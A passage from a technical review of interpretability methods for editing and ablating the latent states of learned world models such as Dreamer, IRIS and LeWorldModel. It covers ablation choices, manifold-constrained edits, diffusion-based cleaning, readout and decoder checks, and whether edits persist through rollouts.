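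A cleaner case comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, whose correct circuit is therefore known. The program calculates what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One of the model's connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Resampling inserts identical information from another input, so the connection appears unnecessary. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. All three scored perfectly against the circuit that resampling implies.

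The same thing would happen in a world model. The latent state of a Pong agent might encode the position of the walls, which never move. Mean and resample ablation would leave that information in place, however much the agent relies on it, because they remove only what varies across the dataset. If ablating part of the latent has no effect, we can conclude only that the part's variation within that dataset doesn't matter.

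The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent across examples of a task, but ablating them hurt other tasks about as much as their own. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples. The main experiments used zero ablation, but both findings also held with mean ablation. In the main setting, the accuracy lost under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of whole components, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neuron circuits from two search methods.

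That is reassuring for broad comparisons but less so for exact numbers, since the average specificity of one set of neuron circuits rose from 29.4 to 36.1 percentage points under mean ablation. Li and Subramani also compared only zero and mean ablation, not resampling, where the earlier disagreement appeared.

Two kinds of resampling can disagree too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same language model activations, changing only the random seed. They ranked each autoencoder's features by how much ablating a feature raised the model's prediction error. They then calculated the percentage of the top 50 that had a match in an autoencoder trained with another seed, counting two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. This percentage measures how reproducible the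 top-ranked features are, not how much the ablations raised prediction error.

In GPT-2, only 4.0% of the top 50 features had a match when every value of a feature was resampled, including its zeros. The share was 83.0% when only the positive values were replaced, with other positive values of the same feature. Among all active features, 46.6% had a match. The gap between the two methods was also large in Llama-3.1-8B (8.0% and 96.5%) but absent in Gemma-2-9B (92.5% with both).

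The explanation is probably that features are rarely active. Each activation in GPT-2 used at most 64 of about 3,000 features, so a random draw from a typical feature's values is nearly always zero. Resampling every value mostly switches a feature off, and it gave nearly the same low figure as zero ablation (5.5%). Resampling while preserving the zeros changes how strongly a feature fires but not when it fires.

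Delisle and Tan trace the irreproducible features to groups that jointly rebuild one dominant direction in the activations. The features in such a group also push in other directions, where their contributions normally cancel. Removing one feature upsets this balance, so it looks important even though another training run would have split that direction among its features differently. The higher figure shows that preserving zeros gives a more repeatable ranking, but doesn't prove that it is the right method. Still, a world model's latent could also contain parts that cancel, and damage from ablating one of them would be weak evidence of what it encodes.

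### What changes when the value is fed back

Several of these lessons should carry over to recurrent latents. Spoofing can occur in any network that combines an edited part with unedited ones. Damage scores from different replacement methods aren't comparable, and a resampled estimate needs many donors. But none of the experiments involved a recurrent world model, and most measured damage in the output of a single forward pass. In Dreamer, the inserted z affects the next h, which affects the next z, and so on through the rollout.

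The experimenter has to decide how long the ablation lasts. After a single edit, the model's later steps can restore or amplify what changed (see the section on the model's own dynamics). Holding the ablation for a whole 15-step rollout prevents the edited variable from recovering, but it feeds the recurrent network 15 replacement values. If they are means, h accumulates the effects of 15 values that never appeared in training.

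A subtler fault of resampling with a new donor at each step is that the value can change too often. Suppose the ball changes direction about once every 20 steps. An ordinary 15-step rollout would contain 0.7 changes on average, but one in which the experimenter drew class 3 or class 17 with equal probability at each step would contain 7. Each value would be valid, but the sequence would describe a ball that keeps reversing. Taking 15 consecutive values from one donor run avoids this.

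Optimal ablation also has to be redefined to specify which prediction steps count towards the loss, because the constant that does least damage to the next prediction may not do least damage 15 steps later. If the ablation lasts for several steps, a fixed sequence of different values might do less damage than one repeated constant, so the guarantee that no other total ablation does less damage holds only if the search covers sequences.

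Averaging the outputs of resampled rollouts can cause the same problem as averaging the inserted value in mean ablation. If half of the rollouts end with the ball at the top and half with it at the bottom, the average picture shows two faint balls, and the average latent may encode nothing. It is safer to calculate one number from each rollout, such as 1 if the paddle moved up and 0 if it didn't, and average those numbers.

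Full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. Each step of a rollout lengthens the paths as extra layers would, so the test needs even more computation. A small effect from ablation is also ambiguous, because other parts of a network can compensate for the ablated one, as the section on normal computation explains.

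### A rule for each purpose

A test of whether a part is necessary should use the total ablation that does the least damage. For a single categorical variable, finding it means trying every class as the replacement. If performance survives any total ablation, the model didn't need that part's varying information for the task. A collapse in performance is weaker evidence that the part is necessary, because a better replacement might have preserved performance.

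When testing a particular content, such as the height of the ball, the replacement value should come from a matched donor that differs in that content and as little else as possible. The value should be checked for fit with both h and the rest of z.

An average effect can be estimated by resampling whole variables from many natural states, called donors, and averaging the outcomes. If the ablation lasts more than one step, each donor's values should stay in their original order. The results should include the average, the spread between donors, and the dataset used.

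## Constructing edits that stay close to natural states

Ordinary play rarely produces a donor state that differs from the recipient only in the property under test, so experimenters often have to construct the edited state. The simplest way is to alter the model's observation and pass it through the encoder.

### Editing the observation

Liu and Chen built their native counterfactuals like this, with s for the full latent state:

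1. Run the model on the real observations up to the step before the edit.
2. Update it with the next real observation, which gives s.
3. Return to the same point and update it with an altered observation, which gives s′.
4. Use s′ as the edited state, or keep the difference δ = s′ − s.

In Dreamer, this procedure changes only z, since h doesn't depend on the latest frame. The new z is the one the model would compute if the ball jumped, but h still encodes a ball near the top. Changing h requires altering earlier frames too.

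Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found that rewriting the history lets an edit persist through a rollout. They trained transformers on Rayworld, an artificial world where two discs drift across a plane and each frame is a single row of pixels. Earlier frames also have to change when the latest one can't show the relevant fact. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives as examples an object hidden behind another and a corridor the agent may already have visited.

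Altering an observation takes a simulator or an image editor, and only the simulator also provides the correct future for comparison. *SparseWAM* (2026) used an image editor on driving scenes to remove the car ahead, insert a pedestrian, or change the scene to night or rain, with 400 pairs of original and edited images for each change. Only 1.82% of the first attempts were rejected, so the method is practical for visible changes. It fails for states that no image can show, such as a 70% chance that an enemy will come through the left door.

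The difference δ can't be reused by adding it to other states when z is categorical. If the altered frame changes a variable from class 3 to class 17, δ has −1 in position 3 and +1 in position 17. Adding it to a state with class 5 gives a vector with two ones and a minus one, which is not one-hot. In Dreamer, differences are therefore only usable for h, but a difference measured at one state may be wrong at another.

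Brodjian and colleagues also tested a method that avoids rendering. They trained a small network, the inverse map, to predict the model's latent from the simulator's state (the positions and velocities of the discs), using only ordinary state-latent pairs. To make an edit, they overwrote the latent at one layer with the inverse map's output for the desired state. They then looked at the part of the predicted frame that should change and scored it on a scale from −1 (matches the original world) to +1 (matches the edited world). With 128 pixels per frame, the inverse map scored +0.59, while editing along a linear probe scored −0.10. When the probe edit was applied at full strength, the probe's output for the edited latent exactly matched the intended position, but the predicted frame barely changed.

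The inverse map's success doesn't show that its latents were natural. Across the Rayworld models, the map explained only 32–58% of the latent's variance, so the overwritten states lacked much of the usual variation. The map also worked only from the layers where the model had already begun to draw the next frame. Brodjian and colleagues think the map writes a rough version of that frame rather than an abstract position. If so, the edit bypasses the representation an experimenter might want to test.

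### Short steps and curved paths

When experimenters edit the latent directly, the simplest precaution is to take a short step. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability in language models as a "validity decay" that grows as an edit pushes activations off the manifold. If experimenters take many short steps, they have to recalculate the direction along the way, because short steps in one fixed direction end in the same place as one long step. On the earlier circle of radius 1, a single step of 1 along the tangent ended 0.41 outside the circle. Ten steps of 0.1, each along the tangent at the new position, end only 0.05 outside it and travel further around.

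Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, apply this idea to concept erasure, which removes information about one concept from a representation while preserving the rest. Each round has five steps:

1. Find the k natural states nearest to the current state s, and their mean distance r from it.
2. Subtract the neighbours' average from each of them and find the directions in which they vary most. These directions form the columns of a matrix B, and σ lists how far the neighbours extend along each.
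3. Take a nonlinear probe for the concept and calculate its gradient at s, scaled to length 1. Call this u.
4. Keep only the part of u that lies along the local directions, with more weight on the wider ones: d = B diag(σ) Bᵀu. Scale d to length 1 to get û.
5. Subtract part of the state along û: s_new = s − λ⟨s, û⟩û, where λ = min(λ_max, εr / |⟨s, û⟩|).

The last formula limits the movement to a fraction ε of the distance to the neighbours, since the local directions describe the manifold only nearby. MANCE retrains the probe every eight rounds because removing the most obvious trace of a concept can leave others.

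Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings, covering 13 language models and 40 attributes of face images. When they applied it after three earlier erasure methods, new probes consistently recovered less of the erased concept, with minimal harm to other concepts. A version with two extra preliminary steps beat the strongest previous method under the same limits on that harm. These tests measure what probes can recover from a representation, so they don't show how a world model would continue from that representation.

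Restricting edits to local directions also limits what they can change. In the earlier example, the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, and natural states lie mostly along the diagonal. If the experimenter wants to lower only the second coordinate, the desired direction is (0, −1). Its projection onto the diagonal is (−0.5, −0.5), so the constrained edit lowers both coordinates equally.

Where a property has a known order, experimenters can fit the whole curve instead of estimating it step by step. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. If γ(a) is the point on the curve at position a, the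 two ways of moving from s₀ = γ(a₀) to s₁ = γ(a₁) are:

- Straight-line steering: s(t) = (1 − t)s₀ + ts₁
- Manifold steering: s(t) = γ((1 − t)a₀ + ta₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it gives on ordinary inputs, and added up these distances along the path. A lower total means a more natural path.

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
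|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curve was better than the straight line by a factor of 2.8. Along the curve, the answer moved through neighbouring days in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

They also trained a small recurrent world model on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up momentum to leave a valley. They moved the encoder's 64-number output from one car position to another along both the straight path and the curved path. Images decoded along the straight path showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination, while those along the curved path showed a car moving smoothly up the hill.

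Both paths start and end at the same points, so this advantage applies only to the values in between. It matters when natural examples of those values are scarce. Curvature seems to be common. In the image generators studied in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), intermediate levels of every attribute lay far from the straight line between its extremes.

The curve also has drawbacks. Its points are averages, so replacing an activation with a point on the curve erases everything else the activation encoded. This matters little in Mountain Car, where a frame shows almost nothing but the car's position. In Pong, a curve for the ball's height would average over all paddle positions, so an edit would erase where the paddles were. The experimenter must also supply labels and decide in advance whether the curve is open or closed, as Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out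 in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. Their alternative learns the geometry from the model's outputs. Its paths were 12 times more natural for weekdays and 2.4 times more natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages.

### Cleaning the state after the edit

Another approach is to make the edit first and then repair the result. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which they call a Generative Latent Prior, on a billion activations from a language model. In training, the model receives natural activations mixed with random noise and learns to predict the direction from activation to noise. Following that direction backwards turns a noisy vector into a realistic activation.

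To clean an edited activation, they rescale it so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and then:

1. Mix it with noise: s_τ = (1 − τ)s_edit + τε, where ε is drawn from N(0, I) and τ = 0.5.
2. Remove the noise in 20 small steps, each of which moves s_τ against the predicted direction.
3. Restore the original scale.

The noise hides fine details, including any that make the edited activation unnatural, and the diffusion model fills in typical ones. When Luo and colleagues steered a model towards an "evil" persona, this cleaning let them increase the steering strength from 2.0 to 3.0 at the same fluency. For all three personas they tested, cleaning gave a stronger persona at equal fluency.

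Cleaning can also remove the edit. More noise allows more correction but preserves less of the input, and at τ = 1 the edit is lost entirely. We can calculate the loss for the two correlated coordinates if we assume that the natural states are Gaussian and the diffusion model is perfect. The experimenter wanted to change only the second coordinate, and the patched state was (1.5, −1.5). With τ = 0.5, cleaning moves it on average to about (0.45, −0.45). Its Mahalanobis distance falls from 6.7 to 2.0, but the second coordinate loses most of its intended value, and the first changes too, although it should have stayed at 1.5.

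Cleaning can also change the output by itself. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, applied the method to networks that model protein sequences. One pass removed over 90% of the excess in their measure of unnaturalness. But when they cleaned activations they hadn't steered, the resulting proteins became more water-repellent, whether they started with high or low water repellency. Without cleaning, both groups drifted towards the middle of the range. The diffusion model had pulled the cleaned proteins towards the composition it modelled as typical. Every experiment with this method therefore needs a control run that cleans an unedited state.

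Cleaning also doesn't always weaken an edit. At the greatest steering strength, it increased the difference between proteins steered up and down from 1.40 to 3.38 on the same scale. But the improvement in naturalness didn't last. After 30 rounds of steering, cleaning and rewriting parts of the sequence, Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished proteins back into the network and found that the cleaned versions were no more natural than the others. A rollout also passes its state through the network repeatedly, so a clean first state may not be enough. The section on the model's own dynamics describes how a manifold-following editor performed in three world models.

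### Correcting the state repeatedly

When the effect of one correction fades, an experimenter can keep correcting. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated corrections to world action models, which predict both a robot's future surroundings and its actions. The corrections were meant to help robots cope with a moved camera, an unusual starting position of the gripper, or noisy images. The simple method adds the average difference between activations on normal and disturbed inputs, with the same strength every time. This can overshoot, because the strength doesn't depend on whether the activation already has the desired value.

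Their feedback method compares the activation at each layer with a target. If e_l is the deviation at layer l, the correction is c_l = −K_l e_l, and the matrices K_l are chosen to minimise

Σ (e_lᵀ Q e_l + c_lᵀ R c_l)

Q sets the penalty for missing the target and R sets the penalty for large corrections, so an activation already on target is not corrected. On the model Cosmos-Policy, this steering improved robustness to all three disturbances compared with no steering, prompt changes, and several fixed-strength methods. The benefit depends on the model. In LingBot-VA, activations on normal and disturbed inputs were hard to separate, so steering was weak.

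Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, corrected every step of a rollout. He trained DreamerV3 world models on videos of a frictionless pendulum, whose energy stays constant. He then searched the main directions of h for a quantity C that barely changed while the model watched a video but differed between videos. The result correlated with energy at 0.967 to 0.975. When the model predicted without new frames, C drifted. With y for the position of h along those directions and C₀ for the starting value of C, each correction was

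y ← y − α(C(y) − C₀) ∇C(y) / ‖∇C(y)‖²

At α = 0.4, the strongest setting, this cut the error of 50-step rollouts by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in three separately trained models. Random constraints of the same form usually made predictions worse, with a median change in error of +53.9%. The effect is small, and Bao measured it on the same videos he used to find C. In one of the three models, the best random constraint cut the error by 21.9%, far more than the learned one. Anyone who combines this method with an edit must also choose C₀ carefully, because a correction towards the old energy will undo an edit that speeds up the pendulum.

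Repeated correction suits control, where the aim is a successful robot or an accurate prediction, but it is a poor way to learn what the model does without correction. Suppose the experimenter lowers the encoded ball in Pong and resets its height at each of the next 15 steps. The ball will stay on its new path even in a model that would otherwise have lost the edit after two steps, because the experimenter keeps supplying the information. Liu and Chen avoided this problem by editing once and then running the model for 12 steps without further changes. Bao's result supports a different conclusion about the model, that drift in C contributes to its errors.

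### Training for natural edits

The methods so far take the direction of the edit as given or adjust it by a fixed rule. Grant and colleagues instead trained the edit to produce natural states, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They started from distributed alignment search and its learned rotation. Ordinarily, the only training signal is whether the patched model gives the intended output. Grant and colleagues added a counterfactual latent loss, which compares the patched state ŝ with s_CL, the average of natural states that have the intended values of all the variables:

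L_CL = ½‖ŝ − s_CL‖² − ½ cos(ŝ, s_CL)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small network that sorted artificial data into ten classes, a variant of the loss, used alone, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy at 99.9% compared with 99.7%. The learned rotation also worked better on classes absent from its training, which suggests that natural edits capture something more general about the network. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

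A more drastic option is to change how the world model is trained. Brodjian and colleagues retrained a Rayworld model so that each frame came from a different viewpoint, which the model received only after it had computed its latent state. The state therefore had to work for every possible viewpoint. In the version with 8 pixels per frame, the score for editing along a linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. Retraining helps people who want an editable model, but it tells those investigating an existing agent little, because the retrained model may represent the world differently.

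### When the question requires an unnatural state

All these constraints can prevent an experiment from separating features that normally occur together, even when it needs to. If the coin is always next to the wall in CoinRun, a diffusion model trained on ordinary latents will tend to move a displaced coin back to the wall. The counterfactual latent loss can't be calculated in this case, because no natural state has the intended combination. Grant and colleagues themselves accept that an experimenter may want an unnatural state, for instance to check that a direction has no effect.

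Brodjian and colleagues showed in experiments on the board game Othello that unnatural combinations can be meaningful. They trained transformers on sequences of moves and then edited the latent to change the colour of one piece. Under the standard rules, the model's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the edited board, and the edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

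It failed completely in a variant where pieces never change colour and each square always receives the same colour. A probe still decoded every colour perfectly, but it could do so from the square alone. The model did not need to represent colour separately, so there was nothing to edit. In another variant, pieces also never changed colour, but colours varied between games. There, an inverse map fitted at a single move scored +0.86, even though no game could have reached the edited boards.

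In these cases, whether the model represented the two properties separately mattered more than whether the combination was natural. An experimenter who separates coin from wall should therefore let the edit differ from natural states in that one respect and constrain it in the others. Encoding an altered level does this without a donor, because the encoder only needs to be able to process the new image, even if ordinary play has never produced it.

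## Decoding the edited state

The quickest way to check an edit is to decode the new latent state and look at the picture. Because pictures are hard to score, experimenters add readouts, which are small networks or linear probes that each predict one quantity from the latent. The full check has five steps:

1. Decode the state before and after the edit and compare the pictures.
2. Apply the readout for the target variable to both states. It should move to the intended value.
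3. Apply the readouts for all the other variables. They should stay where they were.
4. Divide the change in the target by the change in the rest. This ratio is the edit's selectivity.
5. Pass the decoded picture back through the encoder and compare the result with the edited latent.

The results also need controls. Liu and Chen require an edit's effects to differ from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

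For continuous variables, selectivity can be written as

S = (|Δ_target| / σ_target) / mean_j(|Δ_j| / σ_j)

Here Δ is the change in a readout, σ is the variable's natural standard deviation, and j runs over the other variables. If the ball's height changes by 2 standard deviations and the other variables change by 0.4 on average, S is 5. If an edit changes every variable by the same number of standard deviations, S is 1. Selectivity doesn't measure whether the target reached the right value, since an edit that moves the ball twice as far as intended can have the same S as an accurate one.

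For variables with a few possible classes, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, define three scores between 0 and 1:

- Completeness, for the target: C = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)
- Selectivity, for each other variable: S = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m
- Reliability: R = 2CS / (C + S)

P is the readout's probability for each class, δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest δ possible from P_before. Suppose that after an edit the readout gives a 90% probability that the ball is low, so C is 0.9. If the probability that the opponent's paddle is at the top falls from 80% to 60%, δ is 0.2, m is 0.8 and S is 0.75. Reliability is then 0.82.

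Canby and colleagues trained their readouts and the probes that made the edits on different sentences. They chose the readouts' sentences so that the target variable and the other variable were independent. Otherwise, a readout for one variable can partly rely on the other, and an edit to one will seem to change both. In the language model BERT, every editing method they tested showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Edits that inserted a different value of a property were far more reliable than edits that tried to erase it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same completeness and selectivity scores to compare editing methods in newer language models.

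### Moving the arm and the block in Push-T

The blogger orikabeli applied most of this check to LeWorldModel and described the results in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*. The environment was Push-T, where an arm, drawn as a blue disc, pushes a grey T-shaped block towards a target position.

The experiment used five readouts for the positions of the arm and block and the block's angle. Each explained at least 98.4% of the variance on held-out frames (R² ≥ 0.984). An added decoder turned latents into pictures. The test set was ten fixed frames with the arm and block near the centre, where training data were densest. Selectivity compared the shift in the target with the shift in everything else.

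The first of the three editing methods, linear steering, adds a direction to the encoder's activations. Directions from ridge regression, a form of linear probe, moved the arm smoothly by 60 to 340 pixels while the scene stayed coherent. Directions computed from the difference between two average activations, such as those for the arm on the left and on the right, reached a selectivity of only about 2.

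The second method, activation patching, copied the activations for selected image patches from a donor frame at one layer of the encoder. It seemed to fail at first because the donors had the arm in the right place but the block at a different angle. The patch carried over both, and the change in the block's angle dominated the score. Once the donor and recipient had matching block angles, moving the arm left reached a selectivity of 5.49, so a low score may reflect a badly matched donor.

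The third method used a sparse autoencoder and set the features associated with a concept to chosen values. It failed throughout. Of the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position, only two tracked that position more closely than they tracked any other variable. Removing these features changed other variables more than it changed the target. Larger autoencoders, other layers and edits to several features at once didn't help.

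None of the methods moved the block alone. Every edit that shifted the block sideways also shifted the arm by nearly as much. The post attributes this to a correlation the model learned from its training data, in which the block moves only when the arm does, and concludes that no edit to the trained model could separate the two movements.

Three failed methods are not enough to support that conclusion. The encoder processes one frame at a time, so it encodes positions rather than movements. The readouts recovered both objects' positions accurately, so the latent must distinguish frames that have the arm in the same place and the block in different places. The difficulty may be finding the right direction.

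For example, suppose the latent is spread equally in all directions, as LeWorldModel's training encourages, and the positions of the arm and block are weighted sums of its coordinates. The cosine of the angle between the two probe directions then equals the correlation ρ between the positions. If ρ is 0.8, moving the block's readout by 1 standard deviation along its own probe direction also moves the arm's readout by 0.8 standard deviations. If b and a are the unit vectors for the block and arm, moving along b − ρa would leave the arm's readout unchanged, but the step would have to be 1.67 times as long. The post doesn't mention trying this. But overlap alone can't explain the result, because it would affect edits to the arm just as much, measured in standard deviations.

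The readouts could also be at fault. If they were trained on ordinary frames, where the arm is usually close to the block, the arm's readout might partly depend on the block. Forming the native counterfactual from a simulated frame in which only the block has moved would be a good test. If the readouts gave the right values for it, a latent with only the block moved would exist, and the three methods would have failed to find it. The author suggests fine-tuning the encoder on frames with independently placed arms and blocks, which would test whether the data are the cause but would also change the model.

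The success of ridge directions is also open to question, because *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found the reverse in a transformer trained on taxi routes. The experiment changed the taxi's encoded position and checked whether the model's next move suited the new intersection. Directions based on average activations succeeded in 93.0% of 200 scenes, probe directions in at most 59.0%, and random ones in 8.0%. The two studies used very different models and tests. Unlike the taxi experiment, the Push-T test scored edits with readouts, which may favour directions fitted to predict the same quantities.

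The Push-T experiment also showed that a variable can be readable at a layer where it can't be edited selectively. A linear probe for the block's horizontal position already had an R² of 0.73 after the first of the encoder's 12 layers, but selectivity stayed near the level of random edits until the ninth and jumped at the tenth. The experiment didn't run the predictor on the edited latents, so it doesn't show what LeWorldModel would predict from them.

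### Zhang's edits to IRIS

Zhang measured the effect of edits on the model's own predictions. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens, each chosen from a list of 512, and a transformer predicts the next ones. Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames per game and then shifted the hidden state h along a probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + αŵ

Zhang probed IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong, but the reported edits cover only the fifth layer of IRIS on Breakout. At α = 40, the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the next-token predictions with and without the edit was 0.033 for the paddle's position and 0.002 for the ball's. By comparison, replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks gave a divergence above 1.0 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

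Zhang reports a correlation of 0.97 between the edit strength α and the resulting KL divergence, and takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations. But for small edits, KL divergence usually grows with α². For strengths spaced evenly from zero, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97, so almost any direction with some effect would give this result. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The divergence also doesn't show what changed, since it would rise whether the predicted ball moved as intended or a brick disappeared.

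Zhang suggests that the paddle's larger effect means the model relies more on the paddle than on the ball. But a step of 40 may also cover more of the natural range along the paddle's direction than along the ball's. Expressing each edit in standard deviations of the natural latents along its direction would help separate these explanations.

The probing results also show why the type of readout matters. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an R² of −0.27, which is worse than always guessing the average. A nonlinear probe reached 0.91. An experimenter who used only the linear probe would have concluded that the layer did not encode the ball's horizontal position.

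### Why a clean picture is weak evidence

A decoder trained only on natural states may turn an unusual latent into the nearest familiar scene. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe this fault in a model trained on 200 control tasks. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, the encoder and decoder may produce a clean picture with the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from training.

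A decoder can also map many latents to the same picture. Five numbers describe the arm and block in Push-T, while LeWorldModel's latent has 192 dimensions. If the decoder draws only valid scenes, each picture typically corresponds to a 187-dimensional family of latents, and the dynamics model may predict different futures for latents in the same family.

A linear example shows how. Suppose the latent is (p, w), where p is the height of a ball that stays still and w is zero in every natural state. The decoder has no reason to use w, so its output is just p. The learned dynamics are:

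- p′ = p + w
- w′ = w

The second weight in the first line is arbitrary, because training never included a state where w mattered. The natural state (3, 0) and the edited state (3, 1) both decode to a ball at height 3. After five steps, the first ball is still at 3 and the second is at 8.

If the decoder D and the dynamics A are linear, a difference d between two latents doesn't show in the current decoded output when Dd = 0. It stays hidden only if DAᵏd = 0 for every later step k. In the example, Dd = 0 but DAd = 1, so the difference shows when the next step is decoded. Two natural states can also differ this way, for example when a ball is in the same position but moving at a different speed.

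A readout can also miss old information that an edit leaves in place. In the Push-T experiment, orikabeli repeatedly removed the direction that best predicted the arm's position and trained a new probe on the rest. About 21 directions held usable information. Editing along only the first could leave the old position in the others, where the predictor might still use it, and a readout that relies mostly on the first would not detect this. The earlier probe edits in Rayworld showed the same kind of gap between readout and prediction.

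*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) found a direction in h that tracked whether a small DreamerV3 model had recently predicted badly. The direction lay 88 degrees from the space of the 50 directions in which h varies most, so a decoder focused on those would barely detect it. Removing it lowered the score of a probe for this signal by 0.586, more than removing any of 50 random directions did. But the error of the next prediction didn't clearly change in any of five separately trained models. The drop in the score is weak evidence by itself, because a probe will naturally respond when an edit removes the signal it was trained to detect.

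### Encoding the picture again

Re-encoding can catch some of these cases. In the linear example, an encoder given a picture of a ball at height 3 would return (3, 0), which is a distance of 1 from the edited state (3, 1). Hansen and Wang calculate this distance as

u = ‖s − Enc(Dec(s))‖

They applied it to unedited latents their model predicted. Busy scenes inflate u, so they divided it by the typical change in the latent per step. The normalized u had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.80 in absolute value.

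Natural states don't return exactly to where they started either. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that a standard variational autoencoder doesn't consistently encode even typical samples from its own decoder. The experimenter should therefore compare the edited state's u with the u of many natural states, preferably from similar scenes. If u is large for both, the decoder or encoder is probably poor.

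In Dreamer, the test covers only z, because the encoder takes h as given. A false speed or an invented past in h can therefore go undetected. An edit can also pass the test even though it changes more than its target. If it moves the block and the arm together into an ordinary position, the picture will look natural and may encode back to almost the same latent. Only the readouts would show that the arm had moved.

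### When the picture is bad

A decoder can produce a wrong image even when the latent contains the right information. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero, an agent that plans in a learned latent space. In Breakout, the decoded frames lacked the ball even for familiar states that came straight from the encoder. The agent still scored 359 on average, compared with 383 for a version without a decoder. It could hardly have played so well without information about the ball's position, so the latent almost certainly encoded it. The decoder probably left the ball out because it covers so few pixels that omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error.

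If an edited state decodes to a bad picture, the first check is to decode unedited states, which may have the same flaw. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), the block's rotation in Push-T was blurry both in frames the model had just encoded and in frames it had predicted, so similar blur after an edit would not be evidence against the edit.

Decoder quality also varies between environments. *LePlanner* (2026) trained separate decoders for LeWorldModel's latents. In the two-room environment, the typical pixel error was about 0.2% of the brightness range, so a visible fault probably came from the world model. The Push-T decoder was only 3.7 times better than always drawing the average frame. It was good enough to locate the arm and block, but too weak for blur in its images to be evidence of a fault in the world model.

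Probes can help show whether a decoding error comes from the latent or the decoder. Maes and colleagues found that decoded rollouts of a robot arm moving a cube did not preserve the gripper's angle. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.213 with the true angles, so the latent probably lacked the information. For the block's angle in Push-T, the correlation was 0.990, so if a decoder blurs that angle in an unedited frame, the decoder is the more likely cause.

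### Models without a decoder

If a model has no decoder, an experimenter can train one, as *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does for two pretrained image and video encoders. The decoder learns to reconstruct ordinary frames from their latents, so it isn't trained on edited latents.

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a decoder fitted to encoder outputs is applied to predicted latents. It compares the decoded error with the direct distance between predicted and encoded latents, which needs no decoder. Across 15 training checkpoints on Push-T, the averages of the two measures had a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation for individual transitions was only 0.012. Such a decoder may be adequate for comparing models on average, but this result gives little reason to trust it on a single edited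 state.

Reading the latent's coordinates directly can't replace decoding it. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain in *DSReg* that training like LeWorldModel's recovers the world's variables only up to a rotation, even under ideal conditions. One coordinate may therefore mix the positions of several objects, and changing it would move them all. Their method searches for a rotation in which each latent variable affects as few observed variables as possible. They prove that this separates the latent variables if no two of them affect exactly the same observed variables and certain cancellations don't occur.

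The experimenter can also avoid decoding by finding the natural latents closest to the edited one and looking at the real frames that produced them. If the block's position varies widely across these frames, the edit may have no clear meaning. Another option is to measure how far the edited latent is from the native counterfactual. For LeWorldModel, the experimenter could also run the planner from the edited latent and carry out its actions in a simulator where the block really has moved. If the actions work there but fail with the block in its old place, the edited latent encodes the new position in a form that the model can use.

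## Whether the edit survives the model's own dynamics

An edited state can pass every check at the moment of the edit and still lead to the wrong future, because the learned dynamics produce all the states that follow. Those dynamics were trained on ordinary states and may move an unusual state towards familiar ones, which is called pull-back. If pull-back erases the edit, the rollout returns to its old course, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the edited variable doesn't matter.

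The simplest model of fading multiplies the difference between the edited and unedited rollouts by a constant at each step:

dₖ = λᵏ d₀

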